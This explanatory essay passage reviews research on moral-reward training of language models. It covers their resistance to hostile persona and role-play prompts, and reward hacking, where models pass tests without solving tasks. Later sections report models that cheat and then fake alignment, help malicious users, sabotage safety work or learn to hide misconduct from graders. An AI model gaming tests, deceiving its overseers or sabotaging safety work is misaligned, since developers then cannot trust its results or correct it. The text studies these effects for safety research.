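The experiment tested whether the models would still behave well under pressure. Each model read 30 short stories and chose one of four actions in each. In one story, a poor family needs medicine for a sick child but cannot pay, while a rich customer waits impatiently. Singh's scale combines harm, deception, manipulation, selfishness and unfairness into a score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The models then faced the same stories after each of five texts that assigned them a character with no regard for morality. The table gives the average increase in the score across the five texts.

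| Model | No training | Payoff only | Payoff and moral acts | Payoff and moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.032 | 0.031 |
| Gemma, 9 billion | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.046 | 0.061 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.046 | 0.071 | 0.043 | 0.027 |

For the largest model, each of the two moral rewards removed about four fifths of the damage, and it made no difference which one Singh used. The results for the smaller Gemma model were similar but less certain. The Llama results were too imprecise to support either conclusion.

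Without the hostile texts, the largest model's score was already low before training (0.048) and fell to 0.032 after training on reasoning. The training mainly made the model harder to talk out of behaving well. This may also explain how two-player training could help here but not in *Pedagogical Games*, which measured harm in new environments rather than resistance to pressure.

A second experiment used only the largest model, with 205 stories and five training runs for each type of reward. In a quarter of the training episodes, Singh included texts that assigned the model a character. One group of models received a random number between 0 and 4 as its reward, to check whether exposure to those texts alone was enough.

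| Training | Score without pressure | Increase under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random reward | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Payoff and moral acts | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Payoff and moral reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

The random reward had no measurable effect on resistance, so something in the pattern of the judge's scores must have mattered. Fictional role-play, the hardest of the five kinds of pressure, still raised the score of the model trained on reasoning from 0.045 to 0.167, while the untrained model reached 0.280.

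The result for moral acts is odd because the largest model already cooperated in more than 95 percent of rounds before training, which left the reward for acts almost nothing to correct. The reward applied in 10 of 3,040 recorded samples. Singh suggests that rare rewards can still steer training in a useful direction, but it is hard to see how so few could have such a large effect. Singh acknowledges that another equally rare reward, moral or not, might have worked just as well, but the experiment did not include one.

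Singh also compared the largest model's internal activity before and after training, on a scale where 1 means that the patterns match. The average was 0.98 after training with random reward and about 0.82 after training with either moral reward. Adding a single activity pattern from the model trained on reasoning to the untrained model reproduced 83 percent of the average benefit, but only 29 percent of the benefit against fictional role-play. So the effect was more than a set of memorized phrases, and much of it seems to have been fairly simple.

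For comparison, Singh placed a reminder to behave safely in the prompt before the hostile text. The reminder reduced the effect of fictional role-play by only 1 to 14 percent in the largest model, and it made the results worse in most of the tests on the smaller models. Other text in the prompt can weaken a reminder's effect, whereas training changes how the model responds to the whole prompt.

Training with either moral reward also reduced the largest model's accuracy on a standard set of 200 questions about whether an act is wrong or an excuse reasonable, from 78 to 66.5 percent. Although the trained model resisted bad advice better, it got worse at the kind of judgment one would expect moral training to improve.

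Nobody has checked the judge's scores against human moral judgments. If the judge gives high scores to long answers that mention duty, a model can score well by writing them, regardless of what it then does. The judge penalizes reasoning that does not support the move, but this catches only the crudest cases. The judge also has its own moral biases, so a model trained to score well may have acquired those biases instead of becoming more moral by human standards. A single research group decided how harmful or selfish each choice in the stories was, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for measuring how ethical each one is.

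A better control would be a judge that gives equally structured scores for something unrelated to morality, such as clear grammar. If training on those scores also made models resistant, the moral content of the feedback would matter less than it seems. A child who learns that her father likes the phrase "because it's fair" may use it to defend keeping the toys, and if he listened only to her reasons, he would go on praising her.

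### When cheating earns the reward

In the experiments above, the researchers meant to reward good conduct, but training can also reward bad conduct by mistake. For example, a model asked to write working software may find a way to pass the automatic tests without solving the problem. The grading program records a success, and the update strengthens whatever led to the cheating.

Such reward hacking remains common in some models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that the startup Gray Swan compared models and found rates ranging from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

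In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic asked what else a model learns when it is rewarded for cheating. They told a model about ways to cheat, either in its prompt or by training it on documents written for the purpose. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that Anthropic had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and tried to sabotage work on safety.

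The researchers next trained the model on ratings of ordinary conversations. It then behaved well in tests that resembled conversations but still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted on its own. Approval had improved its behavior mainly in situations like those where it was given.

Another remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still learned to cheat and earned reward for it, but the cheating no longer led to much of the other misconduct.

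Other groups have had mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK's AI Security Institute found some of the same spread from cheating to broader misalignment outside Anthropic's training environments. But in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model trained by reinforcement learning alone learned to cheat, and sometimes found new ways to cheat in new environments, without becoming more broadly misaligned. Unlike some of Anthropic's models, it had not first been trained on documents about cheating.

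OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating. The model gave no misaligned answers in the main test, but a pattern of internal activity that the researchers had linked to toxic characters was stronger in it than in a comparison model. The training may have pushed the model slightly toward broader misconduct, but not far enough to show in its answers.

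Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore lead it to other misconduct, but often doesn't. The Anthropic experiment used realistic tasks, so it is strong evidence that this can happen. But it is weak evidence about how often it happens in ordinary training, where developers don't set out to teach a model how to cheat.

### What permission changes

The most interesting result for a theory of praise and blame is that permission changed what the model learned, even though the rewarded behavior and the reward stayed the same. Similarly, a boy applauded for knocking another boy over in a game of rugby learns to tackle, but if he gets the same applause for doing it in the playground, he may learn to be a bully.

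The experiment shows that what a model learns from a reward can depend on what the rewarded act means in its context. It does not show that the meaning of feedback matters to a machine as it does to a person, because the researchers changed the description of the act and left the feedback the same. The reward was a number from a program that had no information about rugby, playgrounds or permission. Context could affect what the model learns in at least two ways that don't require it to grasp that anyone approves of the act.

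The first involves associations in the texts the model was originally trained on. In stories and news reports, people who cheat when they shouldn't also tend to lie and betray others. Suppose that a model writes like an unscrupulous character 5 percent of the time and like an honest one otherwise. When cheating is forbidden, the unscrupulous character cheats half the time, which is 50 times as often as the honest one, who cheats 1 percent of the time. If cheating earns the reward, and training strengthens each character in proportion to how often it earns that reward, the unscrupulous character's share rises from 5 percent to about 72 percent.

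If the prompt permits cheating, the unscrupulous character might cheat 90 percent of the time and the honest one 80 percent. Rewarding cheating then raises the unscrupulous character's share only from 5 to about 6 percent. On this explanation, permission works like one of Strawson's excuses, because it changes what the act reveals about the person who did it. But the effect requires only statistics about who does what, not any concern for goodwill.

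This explanation fits the toxic pattern that OpenAI's researchers found. It may also help explain why results differ between laboratories, since models trained on different texts would associate cheating with different things. The title of OpenAI's paper makes the stronger claim that such features *control* the spread of misconduct.

The second explanation is simpler and concerns only how much training has to change the model. A model that cheats 2 percent of the time has a θ of about −3.9, by the formula from the cheese and grapes example, 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)). To make it cheat 99 percent of the time, training has to raise θ by 8.5. If permission in the prompt has already raised the rate to 80 percent, an increase of 3.2 is enough. Smaller changes to the weights may have fewer side effects, regardless of what the rewarded act means.

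Researchers could separate the two explanations by comparing prompts that make cheating equally likely but describe it differently. They could tell the model in one prompt that cheating is fine here, and in the other that it is wrong but the model should do it anyway. If misconduct spreads only after the second prompt, the size of the change can't fully explain the spread. If it spreads equally after both, the moral description has little effect.

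In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), researchers from several laboratories propose a more general, formal way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could be used to investigate whether reward favors sabotage directly or whether sabotage increases because it tends to accompany cheating.

Permission also has a drawback, since the model keeps cheating wherever it has permission, and a developer who wants honest work would rather not reward cheating at all. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, sets out early guidelines for training. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, these include fixing training tasks so that cheating brings no reward, and penalizing models that try to exploit them. Because penalties can also teach a model to hide misconduct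 instead of giving it up, under the guidelines automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that some graders did see it in earlier OpenAI training.
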